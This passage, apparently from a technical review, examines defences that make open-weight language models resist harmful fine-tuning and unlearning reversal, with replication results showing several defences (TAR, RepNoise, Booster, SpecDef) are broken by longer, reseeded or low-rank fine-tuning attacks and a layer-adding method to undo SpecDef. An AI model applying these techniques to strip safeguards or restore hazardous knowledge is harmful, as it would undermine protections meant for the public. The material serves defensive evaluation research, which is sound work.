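This suggested a simple repair. After each epoch, Pan's procedure measures accuracy under a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, it replaces the weights with their running average. Pan combined this with a stronger single-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the repair, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5%. The repair was very sensitive to the timing of the reset. In one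 run, a threshold of eight points gave a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of ten triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and accuracy ended at 7.9%.

The explanation is less well supported than the measurements. Pan argues that the weights drift at random in directions that the loss ignores, and that averaging cancels the drift. But Pan says this does not hold for plain FGSM training, which produced most of the measurements. There, the drift has a consistent direction and eventually moves the average too. Resets did not fully rescue plain FGSM training either, and accuracy ended at 38%. Pan also notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

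Defences that simulate a single step of fine-tuning, such as Booster and sharpness-aware unlearning, could in principle fail in the same way. A model can lower the training loss by making that one step harmless, even if two smaller steps would still be harmful.

### Opposed objectives in one optimiser

Most optimisers use past gradients as well as the current one, which causes instability when alternate steps minimise opposed losses. With momentum, the optimiser updates a running total, m ← αm + g, where g is the current gradient and α is typically 0.9. It then moves the weights against m instead of g.

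Suppose the forget loss has a gradient of 10 with respect to some weight and the retain loss has a gradient of −1. A forgetting step that starts with zero momentum leaves a momentum of 10. The next preservation step carries over 9 of this and adds −1, which makes 8. The weight therefore makes a large move in the opposite direction to the small one that would reduce the retain loss. If each objective had its own momentum, the preservation step would use −1.

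However, separating the two objectives' momentum does not change the average update if the gradients stay constant and the steps alternate. Shared momentum settles at 47.9 in forgetting steps and 42.1 in preservation steps. Separate momentum settles at 100 and −10, which also adds up to 90. The separation matters when the gradients change. If the forgetting steps end because the model has forgotten enough, shared momentum still moves the weight in the forgetting direction for the next 15 preservation steps, whereas separate momentum moves it in the preservation direction from the first step.

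Adam also divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. In the example, a single shared optimiser uses a typical size of about 7.1, the root mean square of 10 and 1. Ignoring momentum, forgetting steps are then 1.4 times the learning rate and preservation steps 0.14 times. With separate optimisers, both equal the learning rate. Using two Adam optimisers therefore reduces the weight of forgetting relative to preservation tenfold, which a developer could also do by changing the weights on the losses.

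Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) gave each objective its own optimiser in *DualOptim*, with Adam for forgetting and the original training optimiser for preservation. They tested this on image classifiers that had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10. In ordinary training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the forgetting gradients were much larger and more variable than the retention gradients, as in the example.

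The table shows results for the unlearning method SFRon over five forget sets. The gap is the average distance from a retrained model on four measures: accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets, and the success of an attack that guesses which images were in the training data. The spread is the average standard deviation of the same measures. Both are in percentage points.

| Optimisers | Gap | Spread |
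|---|---|---|
| One SGD | 0.51 | 2.33 |
| One Adam | 1.35 | 1.29 |
| Two SGD | 0.80 | 2.05 |
| Two Adam | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Adam for forgetting, SGD for preservation | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Using two SGD optimisers with separate momentum reduced the spread only slightly. Switching to a single Adam optimiser reduced it more, and using two separate Adam optimisers reduced it most. This fits the calculation above, in which separation changes little for plain momentum but a lot for Adam.

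Zhong and colleagues also prove that the upper bound on the variance of the weights is never higher with separate momentum than with shared momentum. The proof assumes that the forgetting and retention gradients are almost uncorrelated, and it compares the bounds, not the variances themselves. If the noise is independent from step to step and the average gradients stay constant, the two variances become nearly equal over a long run.

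### DualOptim+

Separate optimisers helped language models less. In Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DualOptim+*, the explanation is that the forgetting and retention gradients of language models do not always conflict, so full separation throws away information they share. DualOptim+, published in May 2026, keeps a base B, which is a running average of all gradients, and a separate correction for each objective:

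B ← βB + (1 − β)g

Δ ← βΔ + (1 − β)(g − B)

A forgetting step updates the forgetting correction, and a preservation step updates the preservation correction. The optimiser then moves the weights in the direction opposite to B + Δ, where B is the base and Δ is the correction just updated, and updates the base afterwards. With Adam, the optimiser also keeps a base and two corrections for the squared gradients.

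The accompanying theorem describes DualOptim+ as lying between shared and separate memory. The corrections vanish if the two average gradients are equal, and the base vanishes if they point in opposite directions with magnitudes in a particular ratio, about 7 to 1 with the default of five preservation steps per forgetting step and β = 0.9. But when gradients are constant, the forgetting correction Δ settles at g − B, so B + Δ equals g, as it would with separate momentum. DualOptim+ can therefore differ from separate momentum only in how it responds to changing gradients, which the theorem does not cover.

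The table gives overall scores out of 100, each an average of forgetting and retained ability. "Refusal" means training the model to answer "I don't know", and "entropy" means making its predictions uncertain.

| Task | Summed losses | Alternating, shared memory | DualOptim | DualOptim+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, 5% of TOFU, refusal | 50.9 | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.6 |
| Llama 2, 5% of TOFU, refusal | 65.0 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
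| Llama 3, real people, entropy | 61.3 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3, real people, refusal | 53.3 | 53.5 | 52.7 | 52.9 |

In the two TOFU rows, most of the improvement came from alternating between the losses instead of summing them. The alternating method also took five preservation steps for every forgetting step, but the extra weight on preservation does not seem to explain the whole gain. When Zhong and colleagues lowered the weight on forgetting in the summed loss for Phi-1.5, the overall score never rose above 53.8.

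The strongest evidence for DualOptim+ comes from the entropy test on real people. Full separation reduced Llama 3's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 37%, while shared memory left it at 64% and DualOptim+ at 73%. In the refusal test on the same people, DualOptim+ did slightly worse overall than shared memory, though a version that stores its memory in eight bits scored 55.5. This cruder version beat the full method by 2.6 points, which suggests that differences of this size may be chance. On Phi-1.5, DualOptim+ needed 39.0 gigabytes per graphics card, compared with 33.3 for shared memory and 33.7 for the eight-bit version.

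### Telling the failures apart during a run

Cycling and mixed-up momentum usually show up as oscillating or rising losses. A stuck attacker and catastrophic overfitting are more dangerous because the training loss looks good. Each failure needs a different test to detect it.

| Failure | Test | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker on the wrong solution | Attack the same weights from new starting points, and for longer | A new attack reaches a much lower attack loss |
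| Cycling | Try saved earlier attackers on the current model; halve both step sizes | Old attacks work again; each cycle takes about twice as many steps |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Compare one large attack step with at least ten small ones; track the cosine between gradients before and after the step | The two accuracies separate; the cosine falls towards zero |
| Shared optimiser memory | Repeat a preservation step at a tiny learning rate, on the same batch | The retain loss on that batch still rises |

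The last test works because a small enough step against the retain gradient always lowers the retain loss on the batch that produced it. If the loss rises even at a tiny learning rate, the state the optimiser has accumulated from earlier steps must be changing the step's direction. If it rises only at the normal learning rate, the step is too large.

Detecting catastrophic overfitting requires frequent checks. Teymourian and colleagues saw the cosine begin to drop about 50 batches before the single-step and multi-step accuracies separated. Pan saw a slower decline, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, but this was still shorter than an epoch of about 383 batches. A check at the end of each epoch can therefore miss the warning. Weak attacks cannot replace the ten-step test, because accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse.

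Even the right measurements can miss a failure. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy on held-out images under a ten-step attack stayed at 59% and the cosine at 0.85, but accuracy on test images under a 50-step attack fell to 26%. Pan concludes that the model had memorised the held-out images, but this is hard to accept because training never used them to update the weights. The two tests also differed in attack length, so a simpler possibility is that ten steps were no longer enough.

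## Whether the protection outlasts the simulated attacker

A developer who avoids all these training failures still has to release the model, and other people can then train its weights for as long as they like. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that current defences against fine-tuning are therefore unlikely to last. Their argument has four premises:

1. The developer commits to a set of weights before release and cannot change them afterwards.
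2. The attacker sees those weights and then chooses how long to train.
3. The developer trained against a limited attacker, for example one who takes 64 steps.
4. After release, nothing enforces the protection.

They conclude that enough training will move the model out of the region where the protection holds.

The first two premises follow from publishing the weights. The third is true of any developer, since a longer simulated attack is still finite. The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is weak, because a property can persist without anything enforcing it. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology-protected model on economics, its accuracy on hazardous questions hardly rose. An attacker's gradient pushes directly against the protection, which makes persistence less likely, but some defences have still outlasted their simulated attackers. Henderson and colleagues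 trained a tiny model against 16-step attacks, and it withstood 1,000 steps. In one test, TAR kept the attacked model's entropy near its maximum for about three times the length of the simulated attacks.

In the quadratic example, the influence of the released weights shrinks with every attack step wherever the loss curves upwards, so protection there must eventually disappear. A real loss can have several local minima, and an attacker who starts near a poor one may get stuck there. But the attacker can also discard the weights and train a new model, which limits how much work any defence can impose. Protection is therefore finite, but its length is not guaranteed and can only be found by experiment.

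### Four ways to represent an attacker

To support the third premise, Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and sorted them into four loss templates. Below, L is an ordinary training loss that keeps the released model safe and useful, and Lc is the part of L that measures usefulness. Lh is the prediction loss on harmful answers.

| Template | Loss | Where the protection stops | Examples |
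|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | max L(θ + δ) over permitted δ, plus λLc(θ) | Outside the permitted changes | Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning |
| Information removal | L(θ) − βLh(θ) + αR(θ), where R penalises useful structure in hidden states on harmful text | Once training rebuilds that structure | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | L(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack and R penalises an unwanted result | Beyond the simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
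| Coupling | L(θ) + C(θ), where C ties harmful learning to a loss of ability | Once training breaks the tie | SEAM, SDD |

Most of these defences try to stop the attacked model from becoming harmful, but CTRAP, SEAM and SDD try to make it useless. CTRAP, for instance, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation.

Only the robust-region and look-ahead templates contain an inner attacker, so the durability argument applies to more than bi-level training. These two templates also overlap. Zloczower and colleagues classify AntiDote as robust-region but also discuss it under look-ahead, and the worst-case displacement in sharpness-aware unlearning amounts to a one-step simulated attack.

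### Repeating the original tests

Tamirisa and colleagues described TAR as the first method to remain robust under their own rigorous testing. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the original code to repeat three of the fine-tuning attacks on the published biology model, running each five times with the training data in a different random order. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on hazardous questions to only about 45%. These figures all fell within the range of the new results, but the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

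A single run can easily miss such a weakness. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, one test will usually make the defence look sound, but an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, which pushes the model's hidden states on harmful text towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the fine-tuning data in the same order. When the order was random, at two of the three learning rates the most harmful of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an attacked model with no defence. About three quarters of the test questions had also appeared in the data used to train and attack the model, which makes the original figures hard to interpret.

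Both defences also failed more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used library. With TAR, some attacks produced very large gradients in the first few steps, which probably broke the model before it could relearn anything. An attack designed to avoid this instability reliably restored the hazardous knowledge, so part of TAR's apparent resistance came from the instability of the other attacks.

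The protection in an earlier published version of TAR failed even without an attack. The model scored at chance when the test compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but above 45% when it could reply freely in its normal chat format. The later version fixed this but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

Fine-tuning on TAR's own retain set, which contains nothing the model was meant to forget, also restored most of the hazardous knowledge. TAR apparently suppressed the knowledge without removing it. This result weakens the economics example, since the protection survived one kind of harmless fine-tuning but not another.

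Finally, Qi and colleagues criticised how the original evaluation averaged its results. In the version they examined, 20 of the 28 biology attacks were variants of one method on one dataset. Only two used low-rank fine-tuning, which largely defeated the defence. The average therefore gave the most effective attacks little weight.

### Searching for the best attack

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) let the attacker tune the attack. For each model and type of attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10%. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they are to someone making a harmful request.

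In one study, researchers re-implemented seven defences and applied each to three models with about eight billion weights, using the settings from the original papers. On two of the three models, Booster and three other defences ended with average harm scores within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

Two further defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from around 40% to less than 10% before any attack. This is no better than guessing, since most MMLU-Pro questions have ten possible answers. The 10% limit on lost ability therefore means little for these models. Their average harm after attacks was still at least 0.70, but a high harm score doesn't show that such a model could help anyone do harm.

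Hossain and colleagues then tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, which took at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Under this attack, the harm score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with Booster on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 with the TAR variant on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But against a full-strength attack, every version of both defences had a harm score of at least 0.82.

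This supports the claim that protection depends on the attacker's budget, though the two attacks also differed in how much of their data was harmful. It may explain why Booster did well in AntiDote's tests but poorly in PATCHER's, where the attacker could change every weight. Keeping the best of 40 settings slightly exaggerates harm because it favours lucky runs, but this affects both defended and undefended models.

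### Continuing one attack for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of training time more directly, by keeping the attack fixed and letting it continue. They applied six defences to four models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. Every run used low-rank fine-tuning on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They measured harm and general ability at 21 points during each run, and attacked the undefended models the same way for comparison.

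All 72 models were more harmful at the end of their runs than at release. Their StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because any rise in harm counts as a failure, even one of 0.022. A defence could work almost perfectly and still fail this test. The comparison with undefended models is more informative and worse for the defences. In most runs, harm rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning, but in many of these runs the delay must have been short.

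Their experiment provides less evidence about long simulated attacks. Of the six defences tested, only Booster and CTRAP simulate fine-tuning, and each simulates a single step. The tests did not include TAR or PATCHER. Each run used only one random seed, and Qi and colleagues' results show that relying on a single seed can be misleading.

### Resistance and damage

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence also succeeds if the attack ruins the model. The table shows four of Zloczower and colleagues' runs at the highest learning rate. Ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests. VAA trains the model to stay safe under small changes to its weights, with extra attention to the safety examples it handles worst.

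| Defence and model | Harm during the attack | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

With Vaccine, the attacker got a model that was more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, which is meant to destroy the model's ability, the attacker lost only seven points of that ability. VAA did much better. On Qwen3, the attack reduced ability to about the level of guessing. On Zephyr, harm stayed low at all three learning rates. The Zephyr result is the best evidence in the study that a defence can last well beyond its simulated attacker. However, the undefended Zephyr had an ability of 0.664, which means the defence itself did much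 of the damage before any attack.

An earlier comparison found the same combination. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried eleven attacks on models trained with eight unlearning methods. After the most effective attack, TAR's accuracy on hazardous biology was 36%, while the other seven methods ended between 57% and 71%. But TAR scored 0.12 on a test of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and often struggled to write fluently. The models that did write fluently were all easy to attack. A damaged model can resist an attack because it learns everything badly, and neither study distinguishes this from specific protection against harmful training.

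### How long the delay is and what it is worth

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured how long ten earlier defences delayed harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on hazardous biology at several learning rates and counted the steps until it answered more than 60% of the test questions correctly. The table shows the average number of steps for three defences and the undefended Llama-3.1-8B.

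| Model | Accuracy at start | Lowest learning rate | Next lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 23 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | 27.5% | Not reached in 510 | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, accuracy was still just 31% after 510 steps, so a tester who used only that rate would conclude that TAR works. At the highest rate, TAR made the attack 6.6 times as long, but the resulting 66 steps is about the length of one of TAR's own simulated attacks. Part of the delay reflects the TAR model's lower starting accuracy, which left it 31 points to gain, compared with 12 for the undefended model.

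Qi and colleagues suggest describing such protection honestly by rating it the way burglary-resistant safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that an expert with a limited set of common tools needs more than 15 minutes to break into the safe. A defence could likewise be rated by how many steps it withstands against specified kinds of attack.

Increasing the number of fine-tuning steps needed to remove a safeguard helps most when nobody is trying to remove it. Hossain and colleagues confirm that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken refusals, and a user who stops after a few dozen steps may never reach the point where protection fails. The delay also deters attackers with little skill or money. It does less against a determined group, and once one attacker publishes the modified model, nobody else has to repeat the work. The delay must therefore be long enough to stop the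 most capable attacker who is willing to share the model. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but independent testers have confirmed only several hundred.

### Delay as a training goal

Some researchers now explicitly aim to delay relearning. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) measure this delay by taking the model's error on the forget set at each step of a relearning attack, subtracting the error the attacker eventually reaches, and adding up the differences. A model scores highly if its error starts high or falls slowly.

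For an attacker who uses gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that

delay ≤ (λ₁/λ_d) × (starting loss − final loss)

where λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss. The quadratic example shows why their ratio matters. The attacker's step size has to suit the steepest direction. If the flattest direction has a hundredth of that curvature, each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance there. An initial excess loss of 1 then adds up to about 50 over the whole attack, compared with a bound of 100. In the steepest direction, a single step removes the excess entirely.

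Tran and Woo's method is meant to increase both factors. It raises the loss on the forget set by gradient ascent and mixes a little random noise into the weights at every step, because randomly initialised networks tend to have more uneven curvature. It also trains on the retain set to preserve accuracy. However, the formula gives an upper bound, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee a longer delay. If the network has flat directions, λ_d is zero and the bound is infinite, so it gives no information about the delay.

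The method worked well on image classifiers. When the task was to forget 30% of the TinyImageNet training images, its average gap from a retrained model was between 0.024 and 0.027, compared with 0.050 to 0.115 for four earlier methods. It also delayed gradient descent for a long time.

The result reversed on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where Tran and Woo used Adam for the relearning attack because plain gradient descent could not train the model. They added noise, gradient ascent or both to two existing methods for removing nudity, ESD and SalUn. All six combinations relearned faster than the original methods. With both additions, the relearning delay fell from 538.0 to 517.2 for ESD and from 530.4 to 506.5 for SalUn. These differences are only about 4%, and the paper gives no error bars. But the additions also made the models generate fewer nude images before the attack, so the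 models looked safer at release even though they were slightly easier to retrain.

Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam's dynamics. Adam rescales gradients, so weights in flat directions move about as fast as those in steep ones. This can remove much of the delay that uneven curvature causes. Real attackers routinely use Adam, so a guarantee for gradient descent applies to an attacker few developers will face.

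### Limits on slowing an attacker down

Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow down fine-tuning. A developer could release weights in a bad local minimum, but such minima seem to be rare and are hard to find. The developer could also move the weights far from the attacker's target, but attempts at this have worked poorly. The remaining option is to increase the curvature of the loss, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps.

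In the quadratic example, if the harmful knowledge lies in the flat direction, the attacker needs about 2,300 steps to cover 90% of the distance. If the developer multiplies the curvature of the steep direction by 100, training diverges at the old step size. An attacker who compensates by reducing the step size a hundredfold needs about 230,000 steps.

Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, multiplies the largest singular values of some weight matrices by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs don't change. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. With α = 10,000, attempts to relearn hazardous biology made the model collapse within about 13 steps on average, at all five learning rates. SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including by legitimate users.

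The same paper proves that an attacker who understands such a defence can undo it. If the largest singular value in a network with n layers is M, the attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, again without changing the outputs. With M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, it falls to 100. With this method, the number of layers the attacker has to add grows only with the logarithm of the developer's factor. In one experiment with a single protected layer, the attacker had to add one layer when α was 10⁵ and three when it was 10⁹. When SpecDef protected every layer of a small model, the attacker had to make the model 4 times as large for α = 10⁵ and 10 times as large for α = 10⁷. These figures are upper limits on what an attacker has to add, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reverse SpecDef more directly.

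They conclude that controlling the speed of training cannot provide security against informed attackers, but their proof covers only methods that can raise curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs unchanged. TAR, by contrast, changes the outputs and tries to lead the attacker onto a flat, high part of the loss. The case against relying on bad minima or distance comes from earlier evidence, not from the theorem. The exploding gradients that Qi and colleagues saw in TAR nevertheless suggest that TAR depends partly on raising curvature.

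### What a fair test reports

None of the three main evaluations meets every standard that their combined results suggest.

| Evaluation | Repeated attacks | Points measured | Limit on lost ability | Undefended control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Five seeds per attack | Mainly the end | None | Yes, for RepNoise |
| Hossain and colleagues | 40 settings per attack | The end | 10% of MMLU-Pro score | Yes |
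| Zloczower and colleagues | One seed | 21 per run | None, but measured throughout | Yes |

A good test would measure harm and ability at many points during the attack, for both the defended and the undefended model. The developer could then report how many steps each model needs to reach a given level of harm while keeping a given level of ability. The ratio of the two step counts measures the delay. *TamperTest* (2026) follows a similar approach and condenses the whole attack into one number, the tamper resistance integral. This makes defences easier to compare, but it may not show whether a good score comes from a long delay or from low harm at the end.

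Test attacks should run much longer than the simulated ones. Zloczower and colleagues cite a standard check from research on image attacks: double the number of steps and see whether the attack does better. On images, extra steps eventually stop helping because the attacker cannot change any pixel beyond a fixed limit. Fine-tuning has no such limit, so a test can only establish resistance up to the longest attack it includes.

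Testers also need to run separate short attacks. In Zloczower and colleagues' runs, the learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, so the early measurements don't show how quickly an attacker could succeed. Testers should repeat each attack with several seeds and learning rates, and the developer should report the worst result as well as the average. For defences that are claimed to remove knowledge, Qi and colleagues also recommend asking the questions in different formats, and fine-tuning the model on unrelated data to see whether the knowledge returns.

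The report should also state which attacks the test leaves out. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than fine-tuning requires, and without changing the weights.
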